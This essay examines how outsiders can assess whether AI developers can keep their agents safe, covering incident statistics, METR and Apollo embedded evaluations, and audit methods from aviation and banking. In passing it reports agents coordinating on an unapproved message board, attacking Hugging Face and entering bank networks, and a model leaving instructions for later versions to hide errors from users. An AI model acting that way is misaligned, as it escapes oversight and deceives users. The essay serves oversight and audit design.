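A coalition of 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that led to the attack until it shows it can run them in a controlled and responsible way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In effect, they asked OpenAI to prove that it can remain safe. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She had not decided whether to bring charges.

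### Why incident counts mislead

If California's figure is correct, it is alarming, but it can't show by itself that OpenAI controls its agents worse than its competitors do. The number of incidents on record depends on how many happened and on how many the operator found:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share found.

An invented comparison shows how far this can distort a ranking.

| | Operator that searches hard | Operator that barely searches |
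|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Share found | 80% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 30 |

The operator with three times as many incidents has the better record on paper. If regulators or newspapers punished companies based on these totals, each company would have a reason to search less for incidents.

A second, independent search can help to estimate what the first one missed. Suppose an operator finds 40 incidents in its records. An outside team searches the same records without seeing the operator's list and finds 20, of which 10 are also on the operator's list. The operator found half of the outside team's incidents, so it may have found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 80. In general, if the searches find *a* and *b* incidents and have *c* in common, the estimated total is

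*a* × *b* / *c*.

The estimate assumes that an incident found in one search is no more likely to be found in the other. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious incidents. That makes *c* too large and the estimated total too low, so 80 would be more like a minimum. Anthropic has too few known cases for this method, but its first search found three of the four, so it caught at most 75% of all cases.

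Incident counts also need to be divided by the number of agent runs, just as driverless car crashes are divided by miles driven. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym tests in July alone. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 runs would be a rate of 1 in 1,250, while 80 in 100 million would be 1 in 1.25 million. Even the lower rate could be unacceptable if one of the 80 were an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

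Incidents vary greatly in severity, but an email script that never ran and a break-in involving 700 agents each add one to the total. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. A developer may be improving if its incidents become more numerous but milder on both scales.

Who found each incident also matters. When an operator searches harder, its incident count goes up, but the share that outsiders discover first should go down. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI would have looked much better if it had contacted Hugging Face first.

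## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside investigators came to OpenAI only after the July attack on Hugging Face was over. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Such an evaluator might have heard about the agents' message board in May. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, though on very different terms. METR, which has agreements with both companies, had spent the previous year working more closely with developers, at first by reviewing what Anthropic wrote about its own models.

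### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful acts, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model carries out on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

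For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR much more to work with than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had. METR read the full report and an internal critique of it, interviewed key employees, and sent the company a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR could not publish Anthropic's responses to the checklist, so readers have to trust that the answers were satisfactory.

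METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubt was about reasoning that a model does not write down. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue a harmful aim in an "instinctual" way that Anthropic's tests might not reveal, but considered this unlikely in such a limited model. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks.

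Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. The counts are not fully comparable because METR added some new issues, but Anthropic had dealt with many of the old ones. This process improves the report, but it also makes METR partly an editor of the document it is judging.

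METR also compared the full report with the public version and found the redactions justified. Readers who have only the public version can't check this themselves. Anthropic had removed information on differences between its models, and at METR's suggestion it added some detail about what it had removed.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again sent a revised version during the review, and METR assessed that one too.

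METR was more critical in May. Anthropic's February risk report had a section on the danger of AI automating the work of building more capable AI, and METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion there. It objected especially to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

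A small survey can miss an opinion that many employees hold. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees answer a survey, and none thinks the model could do a junior researcher's job. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, as many as 14% of all employees could still think so. At a company with 3,000 employees, that would be more than 400 people. A larger survey would narrow the range, but it would not help if employees are bad at judging what the model can do.

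According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published, including internal tests and the survey. An outsider with only the public report could have called the argument thin but said little about the quality of the evidence. Although METR's verdict does not mean that the risk was high, it shows that METR will contradict a company it depends on for access, which its favourable 2025 review could not show.

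### A risk report on four companies

When an assessor reviews a developer's own report, the developer has already chosen the subject and the timing. METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March.

METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and it wants to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a new release. This approach suits the risk it was studying, because a developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and some models are never released. Assessments tied to releases would miss whatever those models did while only staff were using them.

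Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR also used its own tests, public documents and the findings of an exercise in which it had attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents.

METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' abilities (means), their willingness to do harm (motive), and weaknesses in security and monitoring (opportunity). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected the risk to get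 substantially worse within months.

Events at OpenAI that summer fit METR's conclusion quite well, since the agents organised themselves without permission but staff could still shut them down. The conclusion was so broad that it would have been hard to prove wrong, but a company that took it seriously in May would have had good reason to investigate an unapproved message board.

The report gives partial evidence of the companies' ability to stay safe, because METR looked at how they monitored their own agents. But an assessor who looks at monitoring for one month learns what a company has in place and little about whether it updates the monitoring as its agents improve. METR tentatively plans another round in late 2026, and comparing the two rounds would help show whether the companies do this.

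METR acknowledges that it made compromises. The companies could not block the public report, and this was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw without anyone telling the public, and they could redact their own confidential information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

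Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing. It would be biased only if METR kept equally weak claims that were flattering, and readers can't check that. The right to withdraw quietly is more worrying, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to use it. If a fifth company had joined and then left, the published report could have looked the same.

METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was accurate in the spring of 2026, but the companies needed outside evaluators more after the summer's incidents.

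### The terms agreed in the autumn

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators employee-level access and the right to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic appeared to have softened its position by 8 October. It told Reuters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, while OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval over whole reports.

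The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. But details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and important evidence about the model's risks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is at the top level, which adds access similar to an employee's.

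OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The newsletter thezvi quotes most of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo's account.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
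| Staff | 6 | 6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | 4 months | Unclear | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Model versions and records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Models' internal workings during training |
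| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI | Unclear | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models undermine safeguards, and whether anyone could tell | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training |
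| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise | Two reports, after redactions whose effect Apollo can explain | Findings, after redactions | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI | Some lessons and findings |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | Unclear | METR takes no payment | Unclear | Unclear |

### What each evaluator can find out

METR's team at Anthropic is the only one in the table that could answer all three questions about safety. It can compare the company's written policies with its internal records, test the models, and ask staff what happened after an incident. METR is also investigating the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This should be a good test of the arrangement, because Anthropic's first search missed a case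 and the reason should be investigated.

The ban on seeing model architecture is a minor limitation by comparison. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they are important to the assessment.

At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of later models. In a possible example from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will assess achieved safety by checking whether training rewards such behaviour, whether strong tests can bring it out, and whether it has happened during internal use.

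Apollo will also assess whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour, which is part of OpenAI's capacity to remain safe. But an evaluator could find the monitoring excellent without learning how staff respond to it, and the failure on 27 June was in the staff's response.

METR's assignment at OpenAI covers only one training run, but it could produce unusually good evidence about how much misbehaviour OpenAI notices. METR will have the monitoring records for the run and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Because METR's search is independent, checking how many of the cases it finds the monitors had already flagged would show roughly what share of misbehaviour they catch. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

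Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough and broad enough. This helps outsiders decide how far to believe OpenAI's claims about a model, a major difficulty for the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. In the intended follow-up, Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release models. If it saw several bad results and no delayed releases, that would suggest the results have little influence.

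Goodfire's assignment looks more like consultancy. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether the models are safe.

As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is surprising because that question is the simplest of the three, and the one Illinois will require auditors to answer from 2028. OpenAI has tended to think of outside assessment as the evaluation of models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to claims about their abilities and safeguards.

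### Was this the access that Altman promised?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that it was not. According to thezvi, they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

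Another of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. People who have lost their jobs may be biased against their employer, but the published terms support them on the main point. Unlike ordinary employees, Apollo's evaluators cannot read internal chat or talk to whomever they want.

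The restriction on whom evaluators may talk to matters a great deal. Suppose 10 of a company's 2,000 employees know that somebody ignored a serious alert, and the company lets evaluators talk to 40 employees. Even if it chose those 40 at random, the chance that at least one of them knew would be about

1 − (1 − 10/2,000)<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. A company that picked the 40 itself could make the chance smaller, on purpose or by accident. The obvious remedy is to let any of the 10 approach the evaluators privately. At OpenAI, an employee without prior approval can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Few people will report their manager on those terms.

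Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the records. If it couldn't access those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal publicly and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This is a stronger right than METR had under its spring agreements, which let companies withdraw silently.

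OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Anthropic had offered much wider access a month earlier, which weakens this reply as a defence of a first experiment.

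Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, according to a footnote by OpenAI, METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. METR had wanted about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope.

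Apollo has plenty of time compared with earlier reviews. Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, while the review of DeepMind's safety case took about four. But more time can't make up for evidence that the evaluators aren't allowed to see. By early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. An inconclusive report would still be better than a falsely confident one, though OpenAI would probably prefer it to a critical one.

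### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to models and computing credits (METR's *Featured Research*). Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. If METR upset a developer, it would therefore lose access but not income.

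Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, say that METR is still not independent of Anthropic, because both have roots in the same AI safety movement (Clubic). If METR shares Anthropic's fears about AI, it may be quick to see danger in the company's models, but it may also give the company's staff too much credit for good intentions. METR's criticism of the automated research section is some evidence against favouritism. Publishing more of the evidence would answer the critics better, because people with different beliefs could then check METR's reasoning.

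Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises a more straightforward concern because it has financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes simulating attacks on the models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic is paying for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

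According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. They are right, because a damaging report could cost Accenture far more than the fee for writing it, even if its staff are scrupulous. QinetiQ was more independent in this respect, since it was not in a joint venture with BAE when it approved the Nimrod safety case.

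Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, and it thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluations. Until then, developers could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund run by someone else. OpenAI's published protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help when individual evaluators hope to work at the company. But even with both measures, a firm that sells other services to the developer still has an incentive to assess it favorably.

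### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public (Infobae). A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so the regulator sends people in to understand them better. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with what an employee has to read. This is probably true if they try to cover everything, but they could still learn a lot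 by choosing a few incidents and following each one from the first alert to the final correction.

A bigger difference is that a bank regulator can order a bank to change what it does, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. Even that power is not enough if the regulator uses it too late. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The US Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank, published the following month, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank correct them in time. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

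The Federal Reserve also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew. More access to documents might have helped a little with that, but not with the findings they had already written down. The supervisors knew about many of the problems and had legal power over the bank, yet they let it take too long to fix them.

Embedded evaluators could easily end up in the same position. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, METR and Redwood found flaws. OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (CNA).

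METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Bank regulators normally keep their examiners' findings secret, partly because bad news about a bank can start a run. Publishing Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings would have alarmed its depositors. AI developers have no depositors, so METR could safely publish how many of its findings Anthropic has left open and for how long, while withholding any technical detail that would help an attacker. Customers and investors might then press Anthropic for a correction that METR cannot order.

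## What an assessor of the capacity to remain safe would examine

Counting the findings a developer has left open would show how well it corrects known problems. An assessor also has to find out whether the developer would notice a new problem and whether anyone there could act on it in time. Safety researchers and aviation regulators have developed tools for examining organisations in this way. They did not design these tools for AI agents, but an assessor can borrow a good deal from them.

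### Tools for examining an organisation

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, studies resilience, by which he means an organisation's ability to adjust to changes and disturbances so that it keeps working. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, divides it into four abilities, which he later called potentials:

- *Respond*: know what to do when something happens, and do it in time.
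- *Monitor*: notice changes, inside or outside the organisation, that could soon become a threat.
- *Learn*: behave differently as a result of experience.
- *Anticipate*: prepare for developments further ahead, such as new technology or new laws.

The assessor asks questions about each ability, such as how long the organisation could sustain a response or how it knows that its warning signs are valid. They then rate the ability on a six-point scale from "excellent" to "missing". The rating should describe how the organisation normally works, regardless of its recent accident record.

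Hollnagel offers no total score or ideal balance of abilities, since organisations differ in which they need most. A fire brigade, for example, needs to respond well more than it needs to anticipate. But in slides on the same method, Hollnagel (2010) adds that an organisation without one of the abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at others. This is a good reason not to average the ratings. Meta was quick to correct its account-recovery problem but slow to notice it, and averaging "excellent" for the first with "deficient" for the second would hide the slow detection.

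Such a rating also goes out of date. *RAG*, a chapter on Hollnagel's method in the book *Safety-II in Practice*, calls the result a snapshot, the same word the AI Security Institute used for its model tests.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, and Michael Tooma, a lawyer, wanted something that company directors could count. *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety* (Dekker and Tooma, 2022) starts from the duties that courts and legislators place on directors and proposes an initial measure for each.

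| Capacity | What the company counts, relative to hours worked |
|---|---|
| Know | Insights collected from workers |
| Understand | Learning reviews, in which staff compare how they do the work with how others designed it |
| Resource | Assessments of whether the company has enough people and skills |
| Monitor | Investigations of work that went well |
| Comply | Legal compliance audits |
| Verify | Share of workers' insights that the company has dealt with |

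Five of the six measures count activity, which is easy to inflate. A company's 500 employees work about a million hours a year. If the company holds 40 learning reviews in that time, it can double its score by splitting each into two shorter meetings. Dekker and Tooma admit that companies could inflate their scores in such ways, and that the index still partly measures administrative work. The share of insights dealt with is more useful, because it shows what happened after somebody spoke up.

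Hours worked are also a poor denominator for an AI operator, because its agents may do ten times as much next year with the same staff. Rates per thousand changes or per million agent runs would make more sense.

Aviation regulators use a scale with four steps, which they apply to each feature of an airline's safety management system. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), from the European aviation regulator, defines them roughly as follows:

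- *Present*: the organisation's documents describe the feature.
- *Suitable*: the feature fits the organisation's size and complexity and the risk of its work.
- *Operating*: staff use the feature, and it produces an output.
- *Effective*: the feature achieves what it is for and makes the operation safer.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority treats whether a feature is "present" and "suitable" as a matter of compliance, and whether it is "operating" and "effective" as a matter of performance. A documentation check can usually establish that a feature is present, but an assessor of the capacity to remain safe has to determine whether it is effective. OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June was operating, because it raised an alert about the agents, but the response was not effective, because the test continued.

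Regulators outside Europe use the same steps. SM ICG, an international group of aviation authorities, applies them in its *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019), which Australia has adopted, according to CASA's *Safety management system (SMS) evaluation tool and guidance*. A new company cannot prove on its first day that its incident procedure works. UK CAA's *Safety management systems* describes a sensible solution, an initial evaluation followed by a later phase that confirms the system is fully operating.

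### A plan for an AI operator

An assessor could use these tools together to examine seven areas. Hollnagel's four abilities suggest most of these areas, and the failures at Cruise, Meta and OpenAI suggest what to test. Each area needs at least one test whose result the operator can't determine in advance.

| Area | Evidence to request | Practical test | Result that counts against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
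| Change control | A log of all changes, with test results | Pick recent changes at random and trace each from request to release | A change reached users without new tests |
| Detection | Alerts, complaints, and a list of work that no monitor covers | Plant harmless faults and time the response | Staff miss faults or find them too late |
| Power to stop and roll back | Names, permissions and records of past stops | Hold an unannounced drill at night | The person on duty has to wait for permission, or a copy keeps running |
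| Staff and competence | Workloads, vacancies and training, compared with the number of changes | Show staff the early records of an old incident and ask what they would do | They dismiss the warning, or have too little time to review each change |
| Learning | Incident reports and proof of corrections | Repeat an old failure on today's system and on similar ones | The failure happens again |
| Anticipation | Dated forecasts of threats and of the effects of planned changes | Ask staff to predict how the next version will behave | They are confident and wrong |
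| Candour | Internal timelines, and what the operator told outsiders | Interview staff privately, with the assessor choosing whom to see | Outsiders received an account without an important fact that staff knew |

Much of this resembles how nuclear power stations are assessed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of experts to assess a plant's safety culture. The experts observe procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions. The paper suggests that AI developers might have to include such assessments in their safety cases, along with evidence on information security and emergency response. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that a safety case built on product tests did not cover the organisation.

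### What thirty traced changes can show

Suppose the telephone company makes 1,000 changes to its agent in a year, counting every edit to the agent's instructions, settings and tools. The company's policy is to retest the agent before releasing any change. An assessor picks 30 changes at random and finds that the company tested all 30 before release.

Suppose a company released about 1,000 changes to its system, and an assessor traces a random sample of 30 and finds that the company tested all of them. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the company skipped the tests for less than about 10% of all changes (3/30), so it may have released almost 100 changes untested. To lower that limit to 1%, the assessor would have to trace more than 250 changes and find that all of them were tested.

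Whether skipping tests on 10% of changes is tolerable depends on how much the tests catch. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 changes would make the agent more dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of those. If the company tests everything, about 4 dangerous changes reach customers. If it skips 100 changes at random, about 4 dangerous ones go out untested and the tests miss about 3.6 more, so about 7.6 reach customers, nearly twice as many.

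Now suppose one of the 30 changes has no test result. The best estimate of the share missed rises from zero to 3.3%, and the 95% upper limit rises from about 10% to about 15%. At that limit, about 9 dangerous changes would reach customers.

The figures change only moderately, but the conclusion changes a lot. The assessor can no longer report finding no exceptions to the policy, and has to find out why this one happened. An engineer may have fixed an urgent fault on a Saturday using an emergency route that skips the tests, and the company may have used that route for 40 changes that year. The assessor should then check all 40 because people made them in a hurry, even though they are only 4% of the total if none were tested.

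A random sample of 30 would have missed all 40 of those changes about 29% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask at the start for a list of every route by which a change can reach customers, and sample changes from each.

The log may also omit some changes, and an assessor who samples only from the log would miss them. To check for this, the assessor can compare last month's agent with today's and look for each difference in the log. This would also show whether the company records changes that its model supplier makes.

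### Planted faults and unannounced drills

To test detection at the telephone company, the assessor could create dummy customers and arrange for the agent to send their reset links to the wrong address. No real customer would lose an account. Suppose the assessor plants 20 such faults over two months and staff notice 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but with so few faults the true rate could be as low as about 72%. The speed of detection also matters, because finding a fault after nine days is little help to a customer whose account a thief has emptied.

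An operator can look more capable than it is if all the faults in the exercise come from its own list of known risks, because the exercise then shows only that staff can find what they are already looking for. The assessor should add some faults that are not on the list.

Dekker and Tooma recommend a related method from computing, chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately make a component fail and watch how the failure spreads. More ambitious versions use a small part of live operations, arranged so that a bad result does little harm. An AI operator could run a simple experiment by switching off a monitor, with a backup running, and seeing how long staff take to notice. Staff can easily mistake a failed monitor's lack of alerts for a sign that the system is safe.

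The assessor needs a time limit for the drill that tests the company's power to stop the agent. Suppose the agent handles 200 password resets an hour, and the company could restore at most 500 stolen accounts without being overwhelmed. If every reset went to a thief, the company would have two and a half hours to notice the problem and stop the agent. The assessor could telephone the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with a realistic report of the problem and time how long the company takes to stop the agent.

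The drill should also include restoring an earlier version of the system, which may no longer work with the current customer database. At least one executive has to know about the drill in advance, so that nobody calls the police or strands real customers. Staff may resent being tricked and become less open with the assessor. It helps to tell them that drills will happen during the year, without saying when.

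Dekker and Tooma argue that decisions in an emergency should move towards the people closest to the work, and that organisations should reward those willing to say stop. The assessor can ask who last stopped a release and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has ever stopped one, written authority to do so is weak evidence that the operator can keep the system safe.

### Whether staff can keep up

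An assessor can calculate whether an operator has enough staff to keep its promises. The telephone company has three reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviewing changes, and a proper review takes five hours. With 500 changes a year, they need 2,500 of their 4,500 hours. With 1,000 changes they need 5,000 hours, so they must hurry or leave 100 changes unreviewed. Those 100 changes are 10% of the total, about the same share that the sample of 30 could not rule out. An assessor who notices the shortage has good reason to trace more changes.

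The reviewers also have to be able to recognise danger. Kalkar and colleagues recommend independent proficiency tests for outside evaluators, like those that forensic laboratories use, and an operator's own staff could take similar tests. The assessor might show them records of a test in which isolated agents used a shared message board, and ask whether that test should continue. An incident the staff haven't heard about works best, because the right answer seems obvious to anyone who knows how it ended.

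Hollnagel argues that an organisation has probably learned nothing if its behaviour has not changed, no matter how many statistics it has compiled. He also recommends studying work that goes well, because there is so much more of it. At the telephone company, an assessor might look at a month in which no thief succeeded and discover that one employee had been reading suspicious requests by hand. If she is about to retire, the company may soon lose that protection.

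An operator can easily appear better at anticipating problems on paper than it is. Dekker and Tooma use the term "fantasy documents" for plans that contain unrealistic claims about controlling very uncertain risks. The people who write such plans usually don't mean to deceive anyone, but a contingency plan is still poor evidence that an operator can cope with the contingency.

Wasil and colleagues suggest testing whether developers can predict how their system will behave in new situations, which is harder to fake. Before an upgrade, the telephone company's staff could predict how many of 200 difficult conversations the new version will mishandle. If they expect 2 failures and see 15, they understand the agent less well than they think, and the company should release it more slowly. Predictions about next year's threats take longer to check, so the assessor should keep a dated copy to check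 later.

### Whether staff tell the truth

The *SMS Effectiveness Assessment Tool*, published by Saudi Arabia's aviation regulator, GACA, tells inspectors to look for reports in which staff describe their own errors, including in events "where no one was watching". These reports are a useful indicator because the person could have kept quiet. At an AI operator, the assessor could compare staff reports with automatic alerts. If every report on file came after an alert, staff may be admitting only errors that had already been recorded automatically.

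Inspectors using the same tool also review reporting rates. Like incident counts, these are ambiguous, because a fall could mean that the agent is safer or that staff are afraid to report. Assessors can help distinguish the two by planting faults and checking whether staff report them. If staff privately tell the assessor that they saw a fault but decided not to report it, the operator has a problem with candour that better monitoring won't fix.

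The assessor should also choose one serious incident and compare the operator's internal timeline with what the operator told regulators, customers and the press. An assessor who did this at Cruise would have found the fact missing from the company's account of the crash in about an hour.

An operator may refuse to provide records or allow interviews. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when an operator refuses without adequate justification. Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that an operator cannot earn a good result by withholding information. Reporting insufficient evidence is fair when the operator is protecting a genuine trade secret. But refusing private interviews is evidence about the operator's candour, and the assessor should count it against the operator.

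### How much access the plan needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. A level describes how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. It is not a safety rating, since a thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
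|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals, samples of logs, safety cases, incident and decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
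| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, safety-related internal messages, and any process or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

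In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 could be achieved immediately and expected that level 2 could be achieved by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if developers and others invested heavily. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Level 1 is not deep enough for the seven-part plan, because the auditor relies heavily on what the company says about itself. Level 2 is nearly deep enough, since its auditors can sample records and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. METR's access at Anthropic looks like at least level 2.

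Unannounced inspections appear only at level 4, where they are meant to catch a company that is actively cheating. To test whether an honest company could stop its agent outside working hours, an assessor can telephone unannounced at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. This test doesn't require tamper-evident logs or hardware inspections, and the operator can agree to it in an ordinary contract.

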